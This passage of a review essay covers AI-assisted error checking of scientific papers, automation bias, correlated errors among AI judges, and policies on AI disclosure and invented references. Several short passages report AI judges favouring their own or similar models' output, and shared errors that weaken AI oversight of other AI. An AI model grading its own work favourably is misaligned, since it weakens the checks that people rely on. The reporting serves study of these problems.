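Models that compare a paper with its code also have good precision but weaker recall. In *SciCoQA* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 85.7% of the discrepancies it reported but found only 51.2% of the known ones. In *Dude* (2026), GPT-5.5 alone reached 93.7% precision and 64.1% recall. A system that combined two detectors raised recall to 82.6% without losing precision.

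### What happens when people rely on software

Automation bias makes expert review less effective than it sounds as a safeguard against the errors models miss and the false alarms they raise.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

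The suggestions in that experiment were simulated, but studies of real language models suggest a similar pattern. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a leading model showed significant automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that radiology residents with more training were much less susceptible in a small breast imaging simulation.

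According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the bias also appears to get worse as checking gets harder, and explanations of an AI's advice do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Both problems are a concern for AI reviews of papers, because the difficult flags take the longest to check and each flag usually comes with a fluent explanation.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some contrary evidence from a trial in ordinary clinical practice. Doctors' notes looked much the same with or without the chatbot's help, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. Experiments with many deliberately wrong suggestions may therefore exaggerate how often people accept errors, although comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few accepted errors.

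An expert with access to a good model also doesn't always do as well as the better of the two would alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement.

An expert and a model working together can do worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 claims correctly and an expert alone judges 80 correctly. The expert reviews the model's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting five mistakes but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, more than the expert alone but fewer than the model alone. The expert improves on the model's result only if more than half of the changes correct mistakes, so the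 expert has to be good at recognizing when the model is wrong.

None of these experiments involved reviewing papers, but reviewers can make both of the usual mistakes. They can accept a false flag, or skim a passage because the software did not flag it. The second mistake may be more dangerous, because even the best systems miss about a quarter of planted errors, and nothing in the software's report shows where those errors are.

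Knowing that AI can invent references is not enough protection against them. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that Maxim Topaz, who has studied AI for 15 years, missed one in his own paper, and that it then got past several layers of peer review. He told CBS that "if it can happen to me, it can happen to anyone". This may have been an ordinary oversight rather than automation bias. Either way, a catalogue search would probably have caught the reference when careful reading did not.

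### When reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors that the first misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30% of errors, as reviewers at the *BMJ* did. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so together they catch 51%. That falls to 30% if they always catch the same errors and rises to 60% if they never do.

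Reviewers who never talk to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 50% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer then catches 30% overall. Two reviewers together catch 75% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 47% in total. Most of the errors they miss are hard ones, so a third reviewer of the same kind will help less than it would if reviewers missed errors independently.

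The effect is much larger with several models. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have caught 99.3%, but they caught 83.3%. Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself, because two of the 40 planted errors that the team examined turned out not to be errors and five were ambiguous. Together, the models still caught considerably more than the best one did alone.

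LLM judges have the same problem when they vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Because models can make the same errors, a unanimous vote of ten models is much weaker evidence than it looks. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

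Choosing a model from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with software built for grading and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places, so combining them brought only small gains.

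Judges can also show self-preference, grading their own output higher than it deserves. *Great Models Think Alike* describes a broader version, in which judges favour models similar to themselves. Not all judges do this. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, GLM-5.1 gave its own citations the worst grades, and the AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents consulted kept recommending rejection of the agents' papers.

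Hiding the author's identity may reduce self-preference, but it doesn't prevent shared errors. If a model writes a faulty analysis because it misunderstands a method, it will probably misunderstand the method again when it reviews the analysis. In one small and contrived experiment from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer examined a function that estimated rates between known values. In all five runs, it questioned an assumption about sorting, overlooked the faulty estimation method and declared the code correct. The experiment is too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests giving the checker something independent of the code, such as a written specification or cases with known answers.

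Running one model several times has had mixed results. Four attempts raised o3's success rate on SPOT from 18.4% to 37.8%, but Litvak found no additional errors by running newer models three times. Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of listing the critical error among them. After ten runs, a person has about 100 suggestions to read, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them is the critical error.

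### Whether software can take over the checking

Those who expect software to check papers better than people can argue that the human standard is low. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same submissions and disagreed on 23% of the decisions. Accepting papers at random at the same overall rate, 22.7%, would have led to 35% disagreement (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Human reviewers are also increasingly short of time. Jayaram and colleagues count 45,354 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2025, up from 17,051 in 2020. Checking one long proof can take days.

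Software is cheap compared with a scientist's time. Litvak paid about $0.30 per paper for GPT-5.5, while a scientist in Kim and colleagues' study needed more than four hours on average just to rate the criticisms of one paper.

Authors also report that software finds errors that people missed. Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 11.6% of the 124 authors who answered a survey said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% of 733 said so. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Even so, only 55.8% of respondents at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

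One reason to keep people involved is that these tests cover only planted errors, which have a definite location and a right answer. No comparable test shows whether software can recognize an unimportant result, a dataset unsuited to the question, or an old idea. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped the comments on 70 papers by topic, human reviewers had written 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper. Kim and colleagues found that the AI reviewers often didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggerated minor problems.

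Replacing every reviewer with AI would also narrow the range of criticism. When Kim and colleagues compared individual points from pairs of reviewers, the criticisms matched about 21% of the time if both reviewers were AI and about 3% if both were human. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that humans had criticized, but made only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms. Replacing only one human with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the panel's diversity. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were new, and experts judged 81.8% of these correct.

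If a field relied on one popular model, an error that the model misses could pass in every paper. Authors could also revise a weak paper until the model no longer flagged problems. Reviewers who stop practising may lose the skill to notice when the software is wrong, a risk that Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge even though they favour automation.

For errors that are objective and easy to locate, the evidence already favours software over a single reviewer with the usual amount of time. There is very little evidence on who is better at judging importance, novelty or the choice of method, and until somebody tests this, there is good reason to leave those decisions to specialists. The studies of automation bias also count against having someone simply read and approve the AI's report, which is the weakest form of human oversight. A person adds much more by reading the paper independently.

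Even a panel of human reviewers may lack that independence. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate from Pangram, which makes AI detection software, that 21% of reviews for the conference ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules. Three such reviews of a paper may all come from the same model, in which case the editor does not have three independent opinions.

### Dividing the work

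A research group or journal can put these findings together as follows:

1. Run the mechanical checks first. Match the references against catalogues, recompute the totals and percentages, rerun the code, and use a proof assistant where a formal proof exists. Make these checks compulsory, and send anything that fails to a person.
2. Have a specialist read the paper and write down its main problems before seeing any AI review. The specialist should say whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow.
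3. Get reviews from at least two models made by different companies, preferably companies whose models did not help to write the paper. Give each model a detailed list of things to check, and require a quotation from the paper with every flag.
4. Look for omissions separately. Reporting checklists, such as CONSORT for randomized trials, list what a paper should contain, so a reviewer can notice a missing item without having to think of it.
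5. Let the specialist compare the reviews and test each serious flag against the paper, the data or the cited source. The specialist can then revise the original judgement, with a note of what changed and why.

Jayaram and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which AI and human reviewers submit their reports without seeing each other's, but they did not test whether it catches more errors. The studies of automation bias give good reason to expect that it would help, and it adds little time because the software can run while the specialist reads.

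Checking the flags is likely to be the slowest step. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than four hours. Specialists can save time by starting with the flags that would change a conclusion if they were right. Bianchi and colleagues also saved time by using a second GPT-5 call to remove false alarms before anyone saw them. But a model may remove a correct flag for the same reason that another model would miss the error, so a sample of the rejected flags is worth reading.

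A group can measure how well it catches errors by occasionally planting some in a copy of a manuscript. Someone who is not reviewing it should make the changes, keep a list of them, and destroy the copy afterwards so that no planted error reaches print. Reviewers should know that the group does this, but not when.

Suppose the reviewers find six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the paper contains about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, of which about eight remain unfound. This estimate is rough because six out of ten is consistent with a recall from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between 14 and 46. Combining results from several manuscripts narrows the range.

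The planted errors also have to be realistic. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and a group that planted errors that easy would greatly overestimate its recall. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, since software is most likely to miss those.

The same method can measure automation bias. Before the specialist sees the AI review, a colleague adds two convincing but false flags and removes two correct ones. If the specialist accepts the false flags, or finds fewer of the errors whose flags were removed than when reviewing without AI, the group should allow more time for independent reading.

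## Responsibility, disclosure and sanctions

A paper's authors are responsible for any errors that remain, regardless of how their research group divided the checking. Journals, conferences and funders broadly agree on this, but they differ widely on what authors must disclose and what should happen to those who did not check.

### Why a model cannot be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals should not list a chatbot as an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People are therefore responsible for everything they submit, including the parts a model wrote. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026)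 give much the same reason, that authorship implies agency and responsibility. The publisher Taylor & Francis adds that an author must consent to publication.

Whoever is responsible for a paper has to explain any mistake a reader finds, produce the data and correct the paper, and their reputation has to suffer if the mistake was careless. A model can't reliably do this work and has no reputation to lose. If authors could share the blame with a model, they would also have less reason to check its work. The organizers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, explicitly reject that excuse. In a statement on invented references, they call it equally unacceptable to fabricate a citation and to let an automated system do it.

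An author list can identify who is responsible for a paper, while a separate disclosure describes what AI contributed. This addresses one objection to listing only people as authors. If AI agents ran the search, wrote the code and drafted the text, such a list on its own credits people with work they didn't do.

Another objection is that nobody can answer for every line of a paper with many authors, since a statistician, for example, can't vouch for the microscopy. The preprint server arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but it makes an exception for the largest teams. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would not suspend thousands of people over one bad submission. It would leave the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted the paper, although it might suspend that person too.

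### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks authors, reviewers and editors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. Authors should describe the use in the cover letter and in the paper, and failing to do so can count as misconduct. Authors also can't cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

The European Commission's guidelines ask researchers to disclose their use of generative AI only when it was substantial. Examples of substantial use include reviewing literature, interpreting data and developing hypotheses, but not basic editing. Researchers are responsible for checking that references exist, what the cited works contain and whether a model's summaries are right. The guidelines aren't binding, but they matter because the Commission is a major funder of research. They recommend that funders ask applicants to declare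 any substantial use of AI in preparing the application and explain its role in the proposed research. They also say funders should not let generative AI assess the scientific content of proposals.

The line between substantial and basic use is hard to draw. The declaration template in the Technical University in Zvolen's *Declaration of generative AI in scientific writing* exempts basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references. An author could easily assume that this exemption covers using a chatbot to tidy the reference list, but the chatbot can invent articles while doing so.

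Disclosing AI help can also lower the quality score a piece of writing receives, according to research cited in the Commission's guidelines. If undisclosed use rarely comes to light, this penalty falls on the researchers who follow the rule. The Commission therefore asks universities and funders to let researchers disclose without being put at a disadvantage, but it cannot stop a referee from marking them down.

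These rules are likely to change again soon. STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, proposed a classification of AI uses in September 2025. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* describes a follow-up effort to set a common standard. STM's *EU COM group on generative AI use in science* reports that the Commission has set up working groups on declaring AI use, peer review and proposal evaluation.

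ICMJE says that editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. The Commission goes further and advises researchers not to use generative AI substantially in peer review. A journal that runs AI reviews alongside human ones therefore needs a secure system or the authors' permission, and even then it would be going against the Commission's advice. Authors have more freedom to run such a review on their own drafts.

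### What conferences and arXiv do

arXiv's policy became widely known in May 2026, when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, described the penalty on X. The trigger is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, are invented references and remarks that the model left in the text, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue has to accept each paper before the author can post it.

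In July, Sigurðsson gave a somewhat milder account. He said that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. He also described the policy as enforcement of existing rules. Analytics Insight reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal.

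ACL acted later in the process than any other conference described here. It had already accepted the papers for its 2026 meeting when a final check of the publication versions found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior organizers confirmed by hand that they didn't exist. ACL then rejected the papers, although some authors had probably already booked travel. Affected authors can still publish the work, but they have to go through the normal resubmission process.

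For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR announced that it would reject papers without further review if the authors had used an LLM extensively without disclosing it, or if the papers contained invented references or other false claims that LLMs tend to produce. Because AI detection software can be wrong, ICLR used it only to choose papers for closer inspection and required a person to find concrete evidence before it took action. ICLR can also reject the submissions of reviewers who post reviews full of invented references or false claims.

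arXiv has also tried to limit the number of papers. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two a month, according to The Insider, and rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv had received a record 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October figure at 42,000. One month's increase doesn't show that the cap has failed, because there might have been even more papers without it. But a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so a group can get around the limit by taking turns.

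### Retractions

On 6 July 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that two Israeli researchers had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references for the commentary. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found.

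A reference manager could have looked up every entry from its identifier. The authors seem to have started from real identifiers, so the case is a poor example of authors inventing support for their claims. It also doesn't quite settle whether bad references alone justify a retraction, because the authors had used AI to make a figure, which broke a separate journal rule.

Other cases had very different consequences. The Hong Kong and *Journal of Medical Ethics* cases below also come from 李 and 梅, and the Korean ones from Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

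| Paper | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary in *PNAS* | Most references untraceable; AI-made figure | Retraction |
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong | Some references invented by AI | Retraction; the professor gave up an associate deanship and research posts; the university said the doctoral student would face its disciplinary process |
| Essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* by a US high school student | Invented references; evidence of manipulated peer review | Retraction |
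| Study of an AI agent by researchers at a Korean state institute | 11 invented references | The researchers withdrew it themselves |
| Government-funded Korean study of China's space industry | Errors in 17 of about 40 references | Retraction and a three-year ban on journal publications |
| NeurIPS paper with the AI researcher Cho Kyung-hyun as a co-author | Invented references | A public apology by Cho |

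Korea's National Research Foundation called the space industry paper the first confirmed misconduct case of its kind involving research that it had funded and that was published in a nationally indexed journal. The paper cited a Chinese policy document on eye health. Retraction Watch has recorded 205 retractions for AI-generated material at Korean institutions since 2023, and another 316 for problems with citations or sources. Some of those 316 may have nothing to do with AI.

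Most papers with invented references face no consequences. When *The Lancet* published the Topaz team's audit of medical papers, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Whether an author is punished currently depends more on who happens to check the paper than on how serious the fault is.

### What one invented reference proves

After GPTZero found invented references in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, the conference's board told Fortune that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

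This claim is right about validity, because a proof doesn't become false when a model garbles a reference in the introduction. Retracting the paper would mark a sound result as unreliable and cast doubt on later work that depends on it, while a correction would fix the reference and keep the result. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis quotes a colleague who considers such references "very much typos". Spinellis thinks many references are mainly for show. He points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has none, and he wants venues to require fewer references and an archived record of the literature search.

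The best reply came from Jessica, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. She argues that we should treat an invented reference as we would an invented experimental result, because authors use references as evidence for their claims. If a reference didn't matter, it is hard to see why authors would include it. She counts a reference as hallucinated only if a reader can't reasonably work out which paper it refers to, so a wrong year or a misspelled name wouldn't qualify.

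She also accepts that honest accidents happen. Just before a deadline, a friend of hers asked a model to fix the formatting of a complete and correct reference list. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as an author alongside some famous names. Jessica still blames the authors in such cases, since machine learning researchers know that models do this and should leave time to check. She cares less about what happens to the 53 papers than about the message to future authors, who will keep taking chances if they expect the conference to excuse them.

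Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." Readers can't watch the experiments, so they have to judge the authors' care from the parts they can check, and the reference list is the easiest of these. The argument depends on how strongly errors in the reference list predict errors elsewhere in the paper.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers come from authors who never check a model's output, and that 30 of these contain an invented reference. If 1% of the other 900 contain one by accident, that adds nine papers, and 30 of the 39 papers with an invented reference, or 77%, come from authors who check nothing. If the accidental rate is 3% instead, the share falls to 30 out of 57, or 53%. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate that an invented reference can be a good reason to examine the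 rest of a paper and still not prove that the rest is bad.

The little evidence available suggests a mixture of cases. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers had probably been written by AI or with a lot of help from it. But heavy use of AI does not necessarily mean that nobody checked the output. Topaz checked his references and still missed a fake, which is a clear counterexample to Dietterich's inference.

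The details of a case can help show whether bad references were an accident. A single bad entry looks like an accident if it clearly derives from a real paper and an earlier draft has the correct version. Seventeen bad references out of 40 do not look like an accident, and neither does an invented source for the paper's central claim. Venues that treat all these cases alike ignore useful evidence.

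Invented references can also harm people outside the paper. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* that falsely cited six scholars, including Sarah Richardson of Harvard. The editor retracted the article and wrote to all six. Attributing a nonexistent work to a real person is worse than a typo, because readers may believe that the person wrote it and holds the view attributed to them.

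### Mistaken and uneven penalties

A penalty this serious needs a reliable finding of fact. When fake references are rare, most flags from reference-checking software can be false alarms, so the human confirmation that arXiv, ACL and ICLR require is essential. But even a careful person can fail to find an obscure conference paper or an old book. Before imposing a sanction, a venue should therefore give the authors a few days to produce a copy of the work, which is very little trouble for it to do.

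Someone could also be punished for a paper they never saw. The Decoder reports that researchers worried people would abuse arXiv's ban by falsely listing others as co-authors. Sigurðsson says that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors, and that arXiv generally refers the false use of a name to the relevant institution. This is a reasonable answer, although the person named may still have to show that they never agreed.

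Uneven enforcement is harder to fix. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes arXiv's ban, mainly as a measure against paper mills, which sell papers and authorships. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of cases a year and handle the appeals. If they pursue only a few, he argues, the threat won't deter many people. If arXiv caught one offending paper in 100, for example, a one-year ban would average less than four days per offending paper.

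The same ban also harms junior researchers more. A year is a large part of a doctorate, and Richardson notes that in computer science, simply having a paper on arXiv can bring status. A professor with a large group may produce three peer-reviewed papers within months of a suspension, while a student may need years. Junior authors also often assemble the reference list, sometimes rushing to meet a deadline someone else set. Joint responsibility helps a little because it gives senior authors a reason to check the references, but it can also lead to a student being punished for a supervisor's mistake.

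Penalties that depend on a paper's standing create another kind of unfairness. A comment under Jessica's post quotes an email from the conference AISTATS, which had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs. The conference lowered the offenders' own papers by one level, so highlighted papers became ordinary posters and ordinary posters were removed. Fifteen papers were removed this way, while an author with a highlighted paper could break the same rule and still present.

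Graduated sanctions would meet most of these objections. Before publication, a venue can reject the paper and allow resubmission, as ACL did. After publication, a correction is enough for an isolated error that leaves the argument intact, and a retraction makes sense when a paper contains many fakes or a main claim depends on one. Long bans are easier to defend for repeated or extensive failures than for a first mistake. Strictness is easiest to justify before publication, because rejection gives authors a reason to check without removing anything from the literature.

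### A record of what was checked

Current disclosures do little to help editors tell an accident from neglect. The Zvolen template has authors name the tool and why they used it, then declare that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed". The same declaration could have appeared in the *PNAS* commentary without necessarily being a lie, since it doesn't specify what was reviewed or how.

Some policies call for more detail about the tool. The European Commission suggests giving its name, version and date, how it affected the research, and the prompts and output where relevant. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the head and neck surgery journal PJOHNS, requires the full prompt and the time and date of the query when authors use AI to generate research results. These details help a reader understand where an error came from, but they don't show whether anybody looked for errors.

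A usable record has a line for each task that the authors delegated. It gives the tool and version, what the model did, what somebody checked, who that was, and how they did it. The result belongs there too, because "48 references checked, two replaced" is more informative than "references checked". An invented example might look like this:

| Task and tool | What was checked, and how | Checked by | Result |
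|---|---|---|---|
| Format 48 references; Claude Opus 5.5, 12 November 2026 | All 48 in the final manuscript, against the publisher's page for each identifier | First author | Two wrong entries replaced |
| Summarize 12 trials; same model, 3–5 November | All 31 factual sentences, against the full text of the trials | Second author | Three corrected, one deleted |
| Write regression code; GPT-6 Astra, 20 October | Rerun from raw data; main estimate recomputed separately; test on data with no effect | Statistician who had not seen the code | Estimates agreed; one sorting error fixed |
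| Improve the English; same model, 14 November | Every change, against the previous draft | First author | Two changes of meaning reversed |
| Suggest related work; same model, 1 November | Existence and relevance of the papers cited; no check for papers the model missed | Second author | Four of 15 suggestions used |

The last line records a gap, which helps a referee decide where to look. The dates also matter. In this example, the model edited the text on 14 November, two days after it formatted the references, so somebody should check the reference list again. Authors should also keep the prompts, the model's original output and the drafts before and after each AI edit. A short version of the record can go in the paper and the files in an archive, with confidential material removed.

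Authors can keep such a record in a spreadsheet as they work, and doing the checks takes longer than recording them. Some will resent the paperwork, and a group that uses a model only to correct punctuation doesn't need it. A more serious objection is that a dishonest author could have a model write the whole record in seconds. An editor can make this riskier by repeating one of the listed checks, or by asking the person named in the record how they did it. A false entry is a specific false statement by an identifiable person, which is much easier to act on than a vague promise of responsibility.

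The record also protects honest authors. An author accused over a single invented reference can show that an earlier draft had the correct entry and which check missed the change. A doctoral student can show which tasks were theirs and which their supervisor had agreed to check.
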